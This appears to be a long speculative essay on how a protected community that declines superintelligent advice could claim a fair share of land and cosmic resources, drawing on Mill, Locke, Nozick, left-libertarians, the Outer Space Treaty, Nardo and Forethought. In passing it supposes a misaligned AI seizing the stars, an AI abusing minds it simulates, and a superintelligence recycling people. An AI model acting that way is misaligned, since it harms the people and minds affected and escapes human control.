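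Yudkowsky admitted that a civilization of the thirty-second century, used to much stranger minds, might say that the infants should have gone their own way and condemn him for subjecting them to the majority. He thought a collective system could correct this mistake later, whereas one built on individual volitions could never be reversed.

An older child is a difficult case because she could become several different adults. At thirty, she may be glad that her parents refused the treatment if she grew up in the valley, but horrified at the thought if she grew up in the town. Both women could be well informed, so idealizing her preferences doesn't settle how to raise her. Almost any adult she might become would want to have survived childhood and learned to read, so a minimum standard should rest on interests like these.

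### People who would not otherwise have existed

Mill also thought parents could wrong a child by having it. He called it "a crime against that being" to create someone without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". He held that a state could legitimately forbid marriage to couples who couldn't support a family, though he left open whether such laws were wise.

It is hard to say how such a child has been harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* sets out the difficulty, which the philosophers Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka made well known. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, so almost any change before conception would have produced somebody else. In one of Parfit's examples, a girl of fourteen has a child and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child. As long as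 the first child's life is worth living, the girl's choice hasn't made that child worse off, because otherwise that child would never have existed.

This applies only to choices that affect who is conceived. The eight-year-old boy exists whether or not he has the treatment, so refusing it can harm him in the ordinary way. But suppose a woman in the valley complains that her great-grandparents should have accepted AI advice. If they had, people would have met and married different partners, and she would almost certainly never have been born.

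The non-identity problem leaves a gap in any limit on zones that is based on harm. On Feinberg's account, harming someone means setting back their interests. A community could then deliberately create children for lives of hardship, and if each life was slightly better than never existing, creating them would harm none of them. In Kavka's example, a couple agree, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. Outsiders could justify freeing the child once it exists, but it is harder to explain what the couple did wrong by signing the contract, since the child would not exist without it.

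The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. In one, David Boonin accepts that such choices are not wrong if the resulting life is worth living. Most people find that very hard to believe in the case of the slave contract.

Utilitarians can instead compare the total wellbeing in each possible future, no matter who is in it. This explains why the girl should have waited, but it is dangerous for the valley. If children who live to 300 are happier, a couple who have a child in the valley do wrong by not having a different one in the town. Every decision to have a child would then be open to challenge. This view also implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

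James Woodward argued that a choice can violate someone's rights without leaving that person worse off. An airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race wrongs him, even if the plane crashes and the refusal saves his life. The slave contract could wrong the child in the same way. But then an enslaved couple who have a child they can't free would also seem to wrong that child, and few people would blame them.

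Elizabeth Harman counts it as harm to cause someone pain, disease or disability, even if that person is no worse off overall. Critics reply that this blurs the difference between cutting a patient open for no reason and doing it to save his life. Bonnie Steinbock avoids the dispute over harm by saying that parents wrong a child if its life has no reasonable promise of a decent minimum, including pleasure, learning and relationships with others.

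A minimum of this kind is probably the best standard for a boundary rule, because it rules out the slave contract without interfering with most families. But the minimum must not rise as people in the town live longer. Some philosophers have discussed drawing the line at average wellbeing, but that could put every child in the valley below the line once most people elsewhere live to 300. Mill's phrase "ordinary chances" has the same weakness. Eighty years among friends was a good life before anyone could live longer, and a fixed minimum would still count it as one.

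### Created digital minds

A zone might also contain minds that run on computers. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that the right computation could produce conscious experience in silicon as well as in a brain. They considered it "not obvious" whether AI systems then, or those soon to follow, were conscious to any degree, and they thought significant consciousness requires a lot of computation and complexity. Today's systems are therefore probably better candidates for consciousness than those of 2023, though skill in mathematics or programming doesn't show that a system feels anything.

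Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that on some accounts an AI that isn't conscious could still have moral status, meaning that its interests would matter for its own sake.

If a digital mind can suffer, a man who torments one in his cellar is harming somebody else. Sealing the cellar to protect the neighbours would not help the victim. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want society to be able to monitor private computers that could house such minds, and to have something like a child protection service for them. The inspector could itself be a digital mind with published code. It would report any crime and then erase its memory of the visit. The valley could avoid such visits by having no computers powerful enough to house digital minds.

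They go further and suggest that regulation may have to reach an AI's private thoughts, because an AI might create conscious beings within its own mind and abuse them. Mill put freedom of thought and feeling first among the liberties he wanted to protect, but he was writing about human minds, which couldn't contain other conscious beings.

A superintelligence might create minds just by working out what people would want. To predict what a farmer would think after years of study, it might have to simulate her in so much detail that the simulation was a person. Yudkowsky replied that a ban on conscious simulations might limit how accurately an AI could predict individuals but still let it predict what humanity would broadly agree on. He worried that the ban could also bias the results. These problems are another reason to ask the farmer what she wants rather than simulate her.

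Created minds also have no say in the rules under which others create them. Yudkowsky imagined a selfish majority approving a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including "creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The existing voters would lose nothing under this rule, and he regarded it as a real possibility under his own proposal. A protected zone that counted only effects on people outside it would allow the same thing.

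Consent protects these minds less than it protects people, because whoever creates a mind may also choose what it wants, whereas custom only shaped what the Mormon wives wanted. Bostrom and Shulman don't think that designing an AI's motives is generally wrong, and they would require informed consent from any AI able to give it. But someone could design an unusually compliant worker and let it copy itself into an enormous underclass, or create a miserable mind that approves of its own existence. Bostrom and Shulman would try to avoid creating a mind likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. Idealizing a mind's preferences might not help, since its designer could choose wishes that survive reflection.

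Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people. A computer running 1,000 of them at 1,000 times human speed would produce a million years of experience in one calendar year, 100 times as much as the whole valley. Owners might also delete minds as soon as better ones became available, so a great many would die young.

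Even happy digital minds could affect people outside the zone. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapid copying could drive wages below what a human needs to survive, while the new minds made almost unlimited claims on public support. Mill called having many children in an overcrowded country a serious offence against everyone who lives by labour, because the extra workers lower wages. He excused such harm through prices when existing people compete for work, but he seems to have thought that adding competitors was different. This difference matters much more if someone can add a billion workers in a week.

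Mill wanted parents to pay for their children's education as far as they could. Similarly, a community that creates digital minds could be required to support them all at a decent standard from its own resources, so that it couldn't claim more of everyone else's resources by making copies.

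## The Lockean proviso and the share of a community that declines idealized rule

If a community has to support its members from its own resources, someone has to decide which resources are its own. Nobody else can use what the community holds, so even a family that farms quietly, burns nothing and never trades affects people who did not agree to this.

When someone takes ownership of an unowned thing, everyone else loses the freedom to use it, as Nozick explains in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). This spillover doesn't work through prices. The loss may be trivial, as when someone takes a grain of sand from Coney Island. But Mill argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that land is different from things people make. Owning chairs doesn't stop anyone else from making chairs, whereas "whoever owns land, keeps others out of the enjoyment of it". He thought it a hardship to be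 born into a world where other people have already taken everything.

### Locke's condition and the last taker

In *Of Property*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke asked how anyone could come to own part of a world that God gave to everybody in common. He answered that people own their labour, so whatever they mix it with becomes theirs. A man who gathers acorns owns them without everyone else's consent, since he would starve if he had to get it first.

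In section 27, Locke wrote that labour gives a right to a thing at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others, a condition now known as the Lockean proviso. In section 33 he compared taking land to drinking from a river, where nobody can complain that another man took a long drink if a whole river of the same water remains.

Nozick doubted that mixing labour with something could establish ownership of it. He asked whether someone who pours his tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice, and whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch or the whole planet. He still thought that any good theory of ownership would need something like the proviso.

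When resources are finite, the proviso implies that nobody can gain a permanent right to them. If ten families take the only ten farms one after another, an eleventh family finds nothing left, so the tenth broke the proviso. But if the tenth family had no right to take a farm, the ninth took the last farm that anyone could rightfully take, and so wronged the tenth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier family, back to the first.

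Nozick avoided the regress by separating two losses. The eleventh family loses the chance to own a farm, and it may also lose the free use of land where it used to graze a cow. A strict proviso forbids both losses, which leads to the regress. Nozick chose a weaker proviso that forbids only the second loss, and he allowed people to compensate for it.

Counting the claimants first also helps. If eleven families divide the land into eleven equal parts, the last family to take its part leaves nobody short. The difficulty returns when a twelfth family arrives, so the rule has to adjust the shares whenever claimants are added.

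### Three versions of the proviso

We need a baseline to judge whether a taking leaves others worse off. Nozick's baseline is a world in which the thing stayed unowned and everyone could go on using it. He thought this baseline was so far below what people produce under private property that owners would break the proviso only in something like a catastrophe. For example, if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* objects that Nozick sometimes compares the whole system of private property with a system of common use, although his theory is supposed to judge individual acts.

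Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka agree with Nozick that people own themselves, but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, argues that once people have appropriated all natural resources, each person has a right to an equal share of their value. Owners pay the value of the natural resources they hold into a global fund, and everyone draws the same amount from it. Steiner sees these payments as redress from people who hold more than their share, not as charity or welfare.

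Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, would let people take resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to get an equally advantageous share. He counts shares as equally advantageous if they let everyone reach the same level of welfare, so a disabled person may be due more resources than others. Following G. A. Cohen, he objects that Nozick's rule lets a "first grabber" take nearly all the gains and leave everyone else living little better than hunter-gatherers.

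### Ten groups and 1,000 units

Suppose there are ten groups of 10,000 people and 1,000 equally valuable units of land, minerals and energy. Nine groups accept idealized rule and can use all 1,000 units with a superintelligence's help. The tenth group, the valley, wants 1 unit. It could have gathered the equivalent of half a unit if nobody had owned anything.

| Version | Baseline | What the valley is due |
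|---|---|---|
| Nozick | What it could have gathered | Half a unit, so 1 unit is more than enough |
| Steiner | An equal share of the value | 100 units, or their rent |
| Otsuka | The same opportunity for welfare as everyone else | Perhaps 1 unit, perhaps well over 100 |

On Nozick's version, the other groups may keep 999 units, or 111 each. They might not have to leave the valley any land if they gave it something at least as good as half a unit. A superintelligence could offer three centuries of healthy life and conclude from the valley's idealized preferences that its people had gained enormously. But judged by their actual preferences, they would be worse off, because they would have lost their farms in return for a treatment they don't want. The proviso therefore protects the valley only if we judge who is worse off by people's actual preferences.

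Locke's text gives Nozick some support. Locke wrote that a man who leaves as much as another can use "does as good as take nothing at all", and the valley can use only 1 unit. But with 1 unit, the valley would have nothing to sell after a bad harvest and no room to grow. A critic in the Mises Review argues against Otsuka that a person who owned everything beyond what others need to scrape a living would have almost absolute command over them, even though they owned themselves. This objection seems at least as strong against Nozick's version, under which the valley might have to accept the superintelligence's advice in exchange for grain.

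Steiner's fund gives the valley much more. If each unit rents for 1 a year, the valley pays 1 for the unit it holds and draws 100, for a net gain of 99. Each of the other groups pays 111 and draws 100, for a net cost of 11. If all rents rise tenfold, so does the valley's gain. The valley would pay more than it received only if its own unit became worth more than a tenth of the total value of all units, so the fund also protects it well against being priced out. The share belongs to individuals, so the 3,000 residents who want life extension could leave with 30 units between them.

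A defender of Nozick could say that the valley would be living off other people's ingenuity, since the units would rent for very little if the other groups hadn't learned to use them. That is partly true, but the rent is for the raw resource, not the machines built on it, and it is high because the nine groups are bidding against one another. None of them made the resource, so it is hard to see why they should have it for free.

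Under Otsuka's version, the valley's share depends on how much its people need. If they live as well on 1 unit as others do on 111, they may be due only 1, which seems unfair to people who are easily satisfied. If each unit does them half as much good as it does others, and welfare rises in proportion to resources, they are due about 182 units and the other groups about 91 each.

The valley's share then depends largely on why it gets less from each unit. Otsuka compensates people for illness or lesser ability, but he equalizes opportunities rather than results. In an example he adapts from Dworkin, Adrian and Bruce start with equal shares. Adrian works and saves while Bruce relaxes on the beach, and Bruce has no claim to the wealth Adrian builds up. A farmer who turns down AI advice looks rather like Bruce. If the valley's lower yield comes entirely from such choices, its share would be nearer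 to 100.

Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003) points out that someone who wants to take a resource would need to know far less under an absolute standard. On Otsuka's rule, a farmer can't tell whether she may fence a field without knowing how well everyone else could live. A superintelligence could work this out, but to measure the welfare of people in the valley, it would have to study them closely and choose between their actual and idealized preferences. Steiner's rule requires only prices and a count of people. That makes it the best boundary rule of the three, although it does less for people who need more than others through no fault of their own.

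### Land as a condition of refusing

Otsuka also thinks a fair share of land matters for political consent. Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its territory. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who can't afford to leave is like a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea. Otsuka would let anyone who rejects a government acquire land outside its control and live there under their own laws.

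The valley's right to decline idealized rule needs the same backing. If declining meant losing the means to live, few people could decline, and the other nine groups' acceptance would be weak evidence of what they wanted. Otsuka admits that a plot of land isn't enough for people who couldn't bear to live alone. He would therefore decentralize power so that people could choose among many kinds of society. He also accepts that a community may adopt highly illiberal rules if its members freely agree to them from a position of equality. Children can't agree in this way, so they would still need separate protection.

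### What the valley may do with the other 99 units

If the valley receives 100 units and farms 1, it has 99 to spare. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka define full ownership to include control over how a thing is used and the right to sell, rent, lend or give it away. They note that egalitarian ownership can take weaker forms, such as joint ownership, under which any use of a resource might need majority approval. The nine groups could then outvote the valley on every use, so the valley is safer with a separate share.

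Selling the 99 units would suit most people now alive, but the grandchildren of the valley's residents might regret it. Otsuka's view would rule out a permanent sale, because he thinks people hold natural resources only for their lifetimes and can't bequeath them. A thirty-year lease would also let the residents change their minds. It suits farmland, which they would get back at the end, better than fuel, which the tenant would have burned.

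The valley could instead keep the units for its descendants, who might one day accept life extension and AI advice and then need far more than 1 unit. One of Nozick's points in favour of private property is that some owners hold resources back for the future. On Otsuka's view, the valley couldn't leave its reserve to its descendants, but each new generation would be entitled to a fair share of its own. That entitlement would be worth little if the other groups had used everything up. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* describes a left-libertarian rule under which people who take resources owe payment to anyone left with less than their share. If the rule also covered people not yet born, the other groups would have to save something for them.

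The valley might also want to leave the units wild, and both Locke and Mill would object. Locke held that if the grass rots inside a man's fence, the land counts as waste and anyone may take it. Mill criticized two dukes who had closed many square miles of the Scottish Highlands so that nobody would disturb the wild animals. He thought people who own land they don't mean to cultivate hold it by the community's permission, and must not deprive others of any benefit they could have got from it if nobody owned it.

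The complaint about waste is serious. The valley supports 10,000 people on 1 unit, so the 99 idle units could support 990,000 more in the same way, and probably far more with advanced technology. The complaint is strongest where leaving a resource unused doesn't save it for later. Unlike ore left in the ground, a star's energy radiates away whether or not anyone collects it.

The reply is that ownership includes the right not to use a thing. If the valley kept only what it used as well as others could, it would keep nothing, because a superintelligence could make better use of every field, including the 1 unit the valley farms. Under Steiner's fund, the valley also bears the cost of leaving land wild. If it holds all 100 units, it pays 100 and draws 100, so it gives up the 99 a year it would receive if it held only the unit it farms. To hold 150 units, it would pay a net 50 a year. The other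 groups have their own equal shares, so they lose nothing they were entitled to.

The right not to use a share still has limits. Nozick denied that the owner of the only island in an area may order a shipwrecked sailor off it, and the valley likewise couldn't shut out people who would die without its spare land. Mill's demand for public access to uncultivated land seems reasonable where visitors do no damage. Mill also opposed letting the dead control property forever, so the valley's elders shouldn't be able to bind their descendants to keep the land wild.

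### The Outer Space Treaty

Present law gives nobody a share of space to sell or keep. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, reprinted in UNOOSA's *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, bars nations from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Article I lets all states freely explore and use space but requires them to do so for the benefit of all countries.

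Governments disagree about whether a company that mines the Moon is using it or appropriating it. Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. Locke used ocean fish as an example of things that labour turns into property. Critics can answer that ore, unlike fish, doesn't replenish itself, so a company that empties a deposit has taken it as completely as an owner could.

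The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles, favour mining and state that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. Seventy countries had signed by August 2026, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). But the accords are not binding and don't amend the 1967 treaty, which has no court or police force.

The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. It bars states, companies and individuals from owning resources still "in place", meaning in the ground. It also commits its members to setting up a system for sharing the benefits fairly once mining is about to become feasible. Few countries have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

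The United Nations committee on outer space is now discussing the question. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, reports that the first of six planned meetings between the committee's regular sessions was on 24 September. Some researchers fear that industrial exploitation of the Moon could do irreversible damage and are calling for a moratorium, according to Pultarova (2026) in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn*. Guerra, in *The Space Gold Rush*, asks how to stop any one actor from controlling access to space resources.

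For the valley, a ban on ownership combined with freedom to mine could be the worst arrangement. The valley has no spacecraft, so it would extract nothing, and it couldn't reserve an asteroid for its great-grandchildren by leaving it alone. The other nine groups could use up everything within reach without claiming to own it. The Moon Agreement's promise of fair sharing is closer to Steiner's fund, but it shares benefits among states and gives special consideration to those that helped explore the Moon. A small community within a larger state would benefit only if its government passed on some of what it received.

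## Dividing cosmic resources among people with different values

Whether anyone disputes the valley's claim to a fair share of space depends on what other people want. The farmers want fields, neighbours and a familiar river, and they would gain nothing from a universe ten times larger. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible would welcome the extra galaxies, however far away. If the farmers keep the valley and the utilitarian takes the distant galaxies, both get almost everything they want.

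### Everyday wants nearby and unlimited wants far away

Nardo (2025), in *Stratified Utopia*, bases a picture of the far future on this coincidence. Nardo calls the farmers' kind of values mundane. Under mundane values, human-scale quantities are enough, the near future matters more, and physical things are preferred to simulations of them. Under exotic values, more resources are always better, all times count equally, and a simulated mind is as acceptable as a biological one. Most people hold some of both.

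In the picture, shells of space surround the Earth. The innermost is our own world without factory farming or extreme poverty. In the next shells out, people live for centuries. Beyond those, they redesign their bodies, and further still they live in simulations. The outermost shells may contain nothing human, perhaps only vast numbers of tiny blissful minds.

A bargaining example shows why both sides might agree to this. Suppose the mundane side values all nearby resources at 100 and all distant ones at 1, and the exotic side does the reverse. If each starts with half of everything, each scores 50.5. If they trade so that the mundane side has everything nearby and the exotic side has everything distant, each scores 100. This trade is the solution under two standard formulas for a fair bargain, Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. It is still the solution under Nash's formula if the mundane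 side starts with only a tenth of everything, because the exotic side would rise from 90.9 to 100.

*Stratified Utopia* nevertheless gives this future only about a 5% chance, which comes from multiplying the odds of four premises:

| Premise | Nardo's odds |
|---|---|
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence at the time of the division | 50% |
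| They still want different resources by then | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

In a later comment, Nardo estimated 5% to 10%. Multiplying the odds treats the premises as independent, and they may not be, because an AI that could enforce any contract would make both the first and the last premise more likely.

Nardo argues that markets, negotiation and even war would send resources to whoever values them most, because each side fights hardest for what it cares about. One reader expected the winner of a war to take everything. That seems more likely if one side is much stronger, since it would have little reason to leave the loser anything.

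The balance of influence could fail if a misaligned AI tried to turn the stars into paperclips, or if aliens reached them first. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, humanity meets expanding alien civilizations after 200 million to 2 billion years, when humanity controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. (The essay gives the upper figure as 1.5% of the observable universe's 2 trillion galaxies, but it is 0.0015%.) Even 100,000 galaxies would be plenty for people who want farms.

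Ordinary wants might also grow. Someone who tells an AI to make him as much money as possible has given it a reason to collect galaxies, even if he only wanted a bigger house. A person who wants to be richer than her neighbour may need distant resources once nobody will sell nearby ones. Nardo answers that status depends more on price than quantity, and that nearby resources would cost far more per unit because they are scarce. People today don't show off their wealth by how much their possessions weigh. A harder case is someone who learns so much physics from a superintelligence that "here" and "now" no longer seem special to her.

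The division might not last, because people in the far future could ignore contracts their ancestors signed. It is more likely to last if defending a region is much easier than conquering it.

### Whether the arrangement would suit the valley

Nardo argues that this future is desirable mainly because nobody would have anything to mourn. Nardo raises the objection that people with mundane values might want distant resources once their values are idealized, so the division would satisfy their actual preferences at the expense of their idealized ones. For a protected zone that is acceptable, as long as the people in the valley can change their minds before others have used up their share. Another objection is that some ways of handling moral uncertainty don't lead to a division. If someone is 51% confident in exotic values and follows the view she finds most likely, everything goes to exotic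 values, including the valley.

Nardo prefers dividing space to dividing time, because if mundane values governed the first million years and exotic values the rest, the valley's way of life would eventually have to end.

People in the valley have more reason to worry about two other details. Nardo wants firewalls that stop information from reaching the inner shells, so that enormous projects elsewhere don't make ordinary life seem pointless and outsiders can't argue people out of it. But a farmer who has never heard of the alternatives hasn't really declined them. Nardo also proposes that when people in the inner shells die, they move to an outer shell if they would endorse this on reflection. Anyone who believes death should be final would stay dead. But a man who refused life extension because he feared a side effect that doesn't exist might be revived in an outer shell, so his idealized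 preferences would override his actual ones after he died. The superintelligence could avoid this by asking him while he was alive, but the firewall rules that out.

A reader asked whether someone who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth. Nardo thought this plausible, unless people with mundane values turned out not to mind immortal neighbours. The 3,000 people in the valley who want life extension would then be exiled because of other people's external preferences. Separate shells make sense for projects that physically get in each other's way, but people who extend their lives can live next door to people who don't.

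### Moral trade and its limits

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggested a simpler version in August 2025, two months before Nardo's essay. In it, most people hold common-sense moral views and turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other galaxies within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the utilitarians to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He owns a tiny part of the world's wealth but can get most of the coins, because their owners would rather have his money.

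Groups can also share the same resources. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Trade achieves much less when both groups want unlimited resources for different purposes. Suppose Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods. Although they agree on a great deal, neither has anything to offer the other, so Annie's share depends almost entirely on what she owned at the start. Either of them could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

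Greater wealth could make such conflicts common. Once people have all the food and houses they want, they will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they still want more of. That might be other people's happiness, but it might also be shrines to themselves or more galaxies than a rival has. Billionaires' current giving is not very encouraging. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return.

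MacAskill and Moorhouse roughly guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 has unlimited altruistic wants, altruists would be only about one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies. An early agreement might avoid some of this competition, because people who are not yet rich still care most about things that a small share can provide. But it would bind them before they knew much about what they were giving up.

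### Four rules for the first shares

Trade starts from what people already own, so someone has to decide the first shares. AI safety researchers have discussed four rules for setting those shares once a superintelligence exists.

One option is to divide cosmic resources according to what people control now, including AI systems. This is roughly what happens by default if property law stays as it is and the profits from AI go to its owners. The valley would get almost nothing, because it owns no AI. The future would also go badly if the owners used the stars badly. And the rule gives people today a reason to seize control of AI systems instead of making them safe.

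Equal division among everyone alive is much better for the valley. If 10 billion people shared 100,000 galaxies, the valley's 10,000 people would receive a tenth of a galaxy, which could still contain billions of stars. But people born later would depend on the generosity of those alive at the time, and one generation's values might become permanent. Groups would also have a reason to win converts and have many children before the division. A supporter of equal shares replied that superintelligence would probably arrive too soon for such efforts to matter.

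The superintelligence could instead use resources wherever they do the most good, without favouring people who already exist. It might then take the valley's farms as well as its stars. One critic noted that people who expected a superintelligence to recycle them into something better would have a strong reason to stop it. The supporter of equal shares objected that utilitarians should use only their own share to pursue utilitarianism, and that people whose shares they demand have good reason to retaliate.

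That is a good defence of the valley's share if equal shares are a fair starting point, but it doesn't explain why only people alive today should get one. Another participant argued that nobody would accept such a rule without knowing whether they would be born early or late. The supporter refused to reason from behind that veil of ignorance, which leaves the question of later generations unanswered. The Lockean proviso answers it by requiring people who take resources to leave something for others.

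The remaining rule rewards people for the good they have already done. It gives people today the best incentives, but someone who did a lot of good in the past may still misuse a galaxy. It can also encourage recklessness. Suppose a researcher can try to save the world herself, with a 10% chance of success, or let a colleague try, with a 15% chance. If the attempt fails, everyone dies and nobody is left to punish the failure. If only the person who succeeds gets a reward, a selfish researcher will try herself. Capping the reward would help, as would judging people by the results they could reasonably have expected.

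The researcher who listed these rules favoured a mixture of doing the most good and rewarding past contributions, and thought a well-designed superintelligence would find something better. Equal shares with a reserve for later generations seem safer as a boundary rule because they require only a count of people. Under the researcher's mixture, someone would have to judge what is good before anyone owns anything.

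### Whether a galaxy can be a private matter

Suppose a man receives an empty galaxy and fills it with statues of himself. Nobody lives there, and its light takes millions of years to reach anyone. He affects other people only because they wish he had used it differently. If such external preferences don't count, his use of the galaxy seems to be a private matter.

However, the man will never visit the galaxy either. His wish about it has hardly more to do with his own life than a stranger's wish does, so it gets little support from Mill's argument that a person's own way of living is best because it is his own. A better defence is that other people have galaxies too, and he has used only his fair share. He then has the final say because he owns the galaxy, not because what he does there is self-regarding. This protection is weaker than the one for refusing medical treatment and leaves more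 room for taxes.

People may also want a tax for their own reasons, as MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026).

### Ten billion people with $100 trillion

In their model, 10 billion people have $10,000 each, or $100 trillion in total. They can spend it on three things. Basics, such as food and shelter, matter a lot at first and then less and less. Private projects matter only to the person who pays for them, and might be simulations of that person or communities that follow their culture. The shared good, which the paper calls consensium, is something everyone values a little, such as new civilizations full of happy people. If person i spends $x_i$ on basics and $y_i$ on private projects, and everyone together spends $g$ on the shared good, that person's score is

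$$u_i = \sqrt{x_i} + 0.025\,y_i + (5 \times 10^{-12})\,g.$$

Someone who decides alone never buys the shared good, because a dollar spent on a private project is worth 5 billion times as much to her. She spends $400 on basics, the point at which another dollar on them adds only 0.025 to her score, and the other $9,600 on private projects.

Now suppose everyone agrees to match whatever she contributes. Each dollar she gives puts $10 billion into the shared good, which adds 0.05 to her score. That is twice what a dollar on a private project would add, so she gives up private projects. She also cuts her spending on basics to $100, where another dollar would add 0.05.

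| | Basics | Private projects | Shared good | Each person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 | 260 |
| Coordinating | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion | 505 |

Everyone's score nearly doubles, although nobody has become less selfish. With fewer than 5 billion people taking part, though, private projects would still be the better buy. A dictator who owned all $100 trillion would spend $400 on basics and the rest on private projects. The paper therefore favours spreading power widely, as long as people can coordinate. According to the paper, people may well value private projects only thousands or millions of times as much as a shared good, in which case far smaller groups would be enough.

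### Why the authors prefer taxation

Full private control over galaxies leads to the worse outcome in the table because everyone has a reason to hold back their contribution. If everyone else contributes and one woman keeps her $10,000, she scores 260 from her own spending and 495 from the shared good, for a total of 755, compared with 505 if she contributes. Voluntary schemes such as assurance contracts have trouble overcoming this incentive, and social pressure probably works only in communities of hundreds or thousands. Governments have long solved the problem through taxes, so Forethought would keep one or a few governments with the power to tax people for goods they vote for.

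The paper also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, a way to avoid free riding without a government. Suppose the universe contains a great many people who reason alike but can never communicate. Each person's choice to fund the shared good or hold back is then evidence that the others are choosing the same. Even a dictator might contribute for this reason. But the argument persuades only people who judge a choice by what it indicates about others' choices, and that theory of rational choice is disputed.

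The model gives everyone the same preferences, so it doesn't show one problem with taxation. The authors admit that a democracy may tax minorities for goods they don't care about. Suppose a valley farmer places no value on the shared good, and her private project is keeping the valley as it is. The tax takes $9,900 of her $10,000, and her score falls from 260 to 10. Exempting everybody who claims not to care would encourage people to lie. Taxing only distant resources might protect her better. The valley's residents would then give up stars they have no plans to use and keep their farms.

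### Preferences for which the result fails

Coordination makes no difference when people always spend fixed shares of their money. If everyone puts 10% towards the shared good whatever it costs, the good gets $10 trillion with or without a deal. Forethought thinks this describes people today fairly well, because those who learn that a charity is unusually effective rarely shift their spending towards it.

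Coordination makes no difference if people's values converge completely, since everyone would fund the same things anyway, or if their values have nothing in common, since there would be no shared good to fund.

In other cases coordination still helps, or at least does no harm, but spreading wealth widely can reduce funding for the shared good. Suppose there are 100 units of wealth, and each person wants 1 unit for private use and after that cares only about the shared good. A single owner keeps 1 unit and gives 99. Ten owners who each value a unit of the shared good at a twentieth of a private unit keep 1 each, so they give only 90. Coordination wouldn't change this, because if all ten gave up their private unit, each would get only half a private unit's worth of the shared good in return. For many preferences with diminishing returns, the shared good does worst when many people hold wealth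 and can't coordinate.

Even when people coordinate successfully, the shared good they choose may be bad. They might agree to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to leave huge regions of space as nature reserves, which the authors consider worthless. They might also coordinate only within a smaller group. A nationalist who values his country's benefit 100 times as much as everyone's would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people.

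### Threats to create what others abhor

An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off than if the other didn't exist, but a threat can leave its target worse off. Suppose Bob has 100 galaxies full of contented animals, and he thinks one galaxy of mistreated animals would be as bad as 50 of his are good. Alice doesn't care about animals. She threatens to fill one galaxy with mistreated animals unless Bob gives her 40 of his. If he agrees, he has 60 left. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he keeps all 100, but the harm cancels out the value of 50 of them. He does better by giving in, though he would be much better off if Alice had never existed.

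MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could destroy most of the value of the future even if people carry out only a few of them. This is especially likely if bad things matter more than good things, or take fewer resources to produce. People with good values might also lose most of their resources to extortion, since they are less likely to make threats themselves. Coordination could make this worse, because a group that agrees on what it values also reveals what all its members would give up resources to avoid.

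A law in every galaxy against cruelty would stop Alice, because her threat requires victims, but it wouldn't stop a threat to destroy something sacred. A law against threats in general would cover both, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept such a law or that it would last. Groups that are good at making threats would have the least reason to agree.

People can also do things that others abhor without threatening anyone. One of Nardo's readers imagined someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering and someone else who would find life in an AI-managed environment torture. Nardo replied that people who are horrified by suffering in nature usually care about the whole universe, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. But owning an extra galaxy helps someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering only if somebody would otherwise have suffered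 there, and it doesn't prevent suffering in other people's galaxies. Nardo admitted to having no good answer for someone who cares only that nobody suffers on Earth, and thought disputes over holy places were more common. Some people would mourn if nobody rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if it replaced the al-Aqsa Mosque. Extra galaxies would not resolve this dispute because both groups want the same site.

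### Victims inside someone else's galaxy

The most serious problem with dividing the universe and forbidding interference is that someone may, in his own galaxy, create minds that can suffer and torment them. Like those of the digital mind in the cellar, their interests count, however far away they are.

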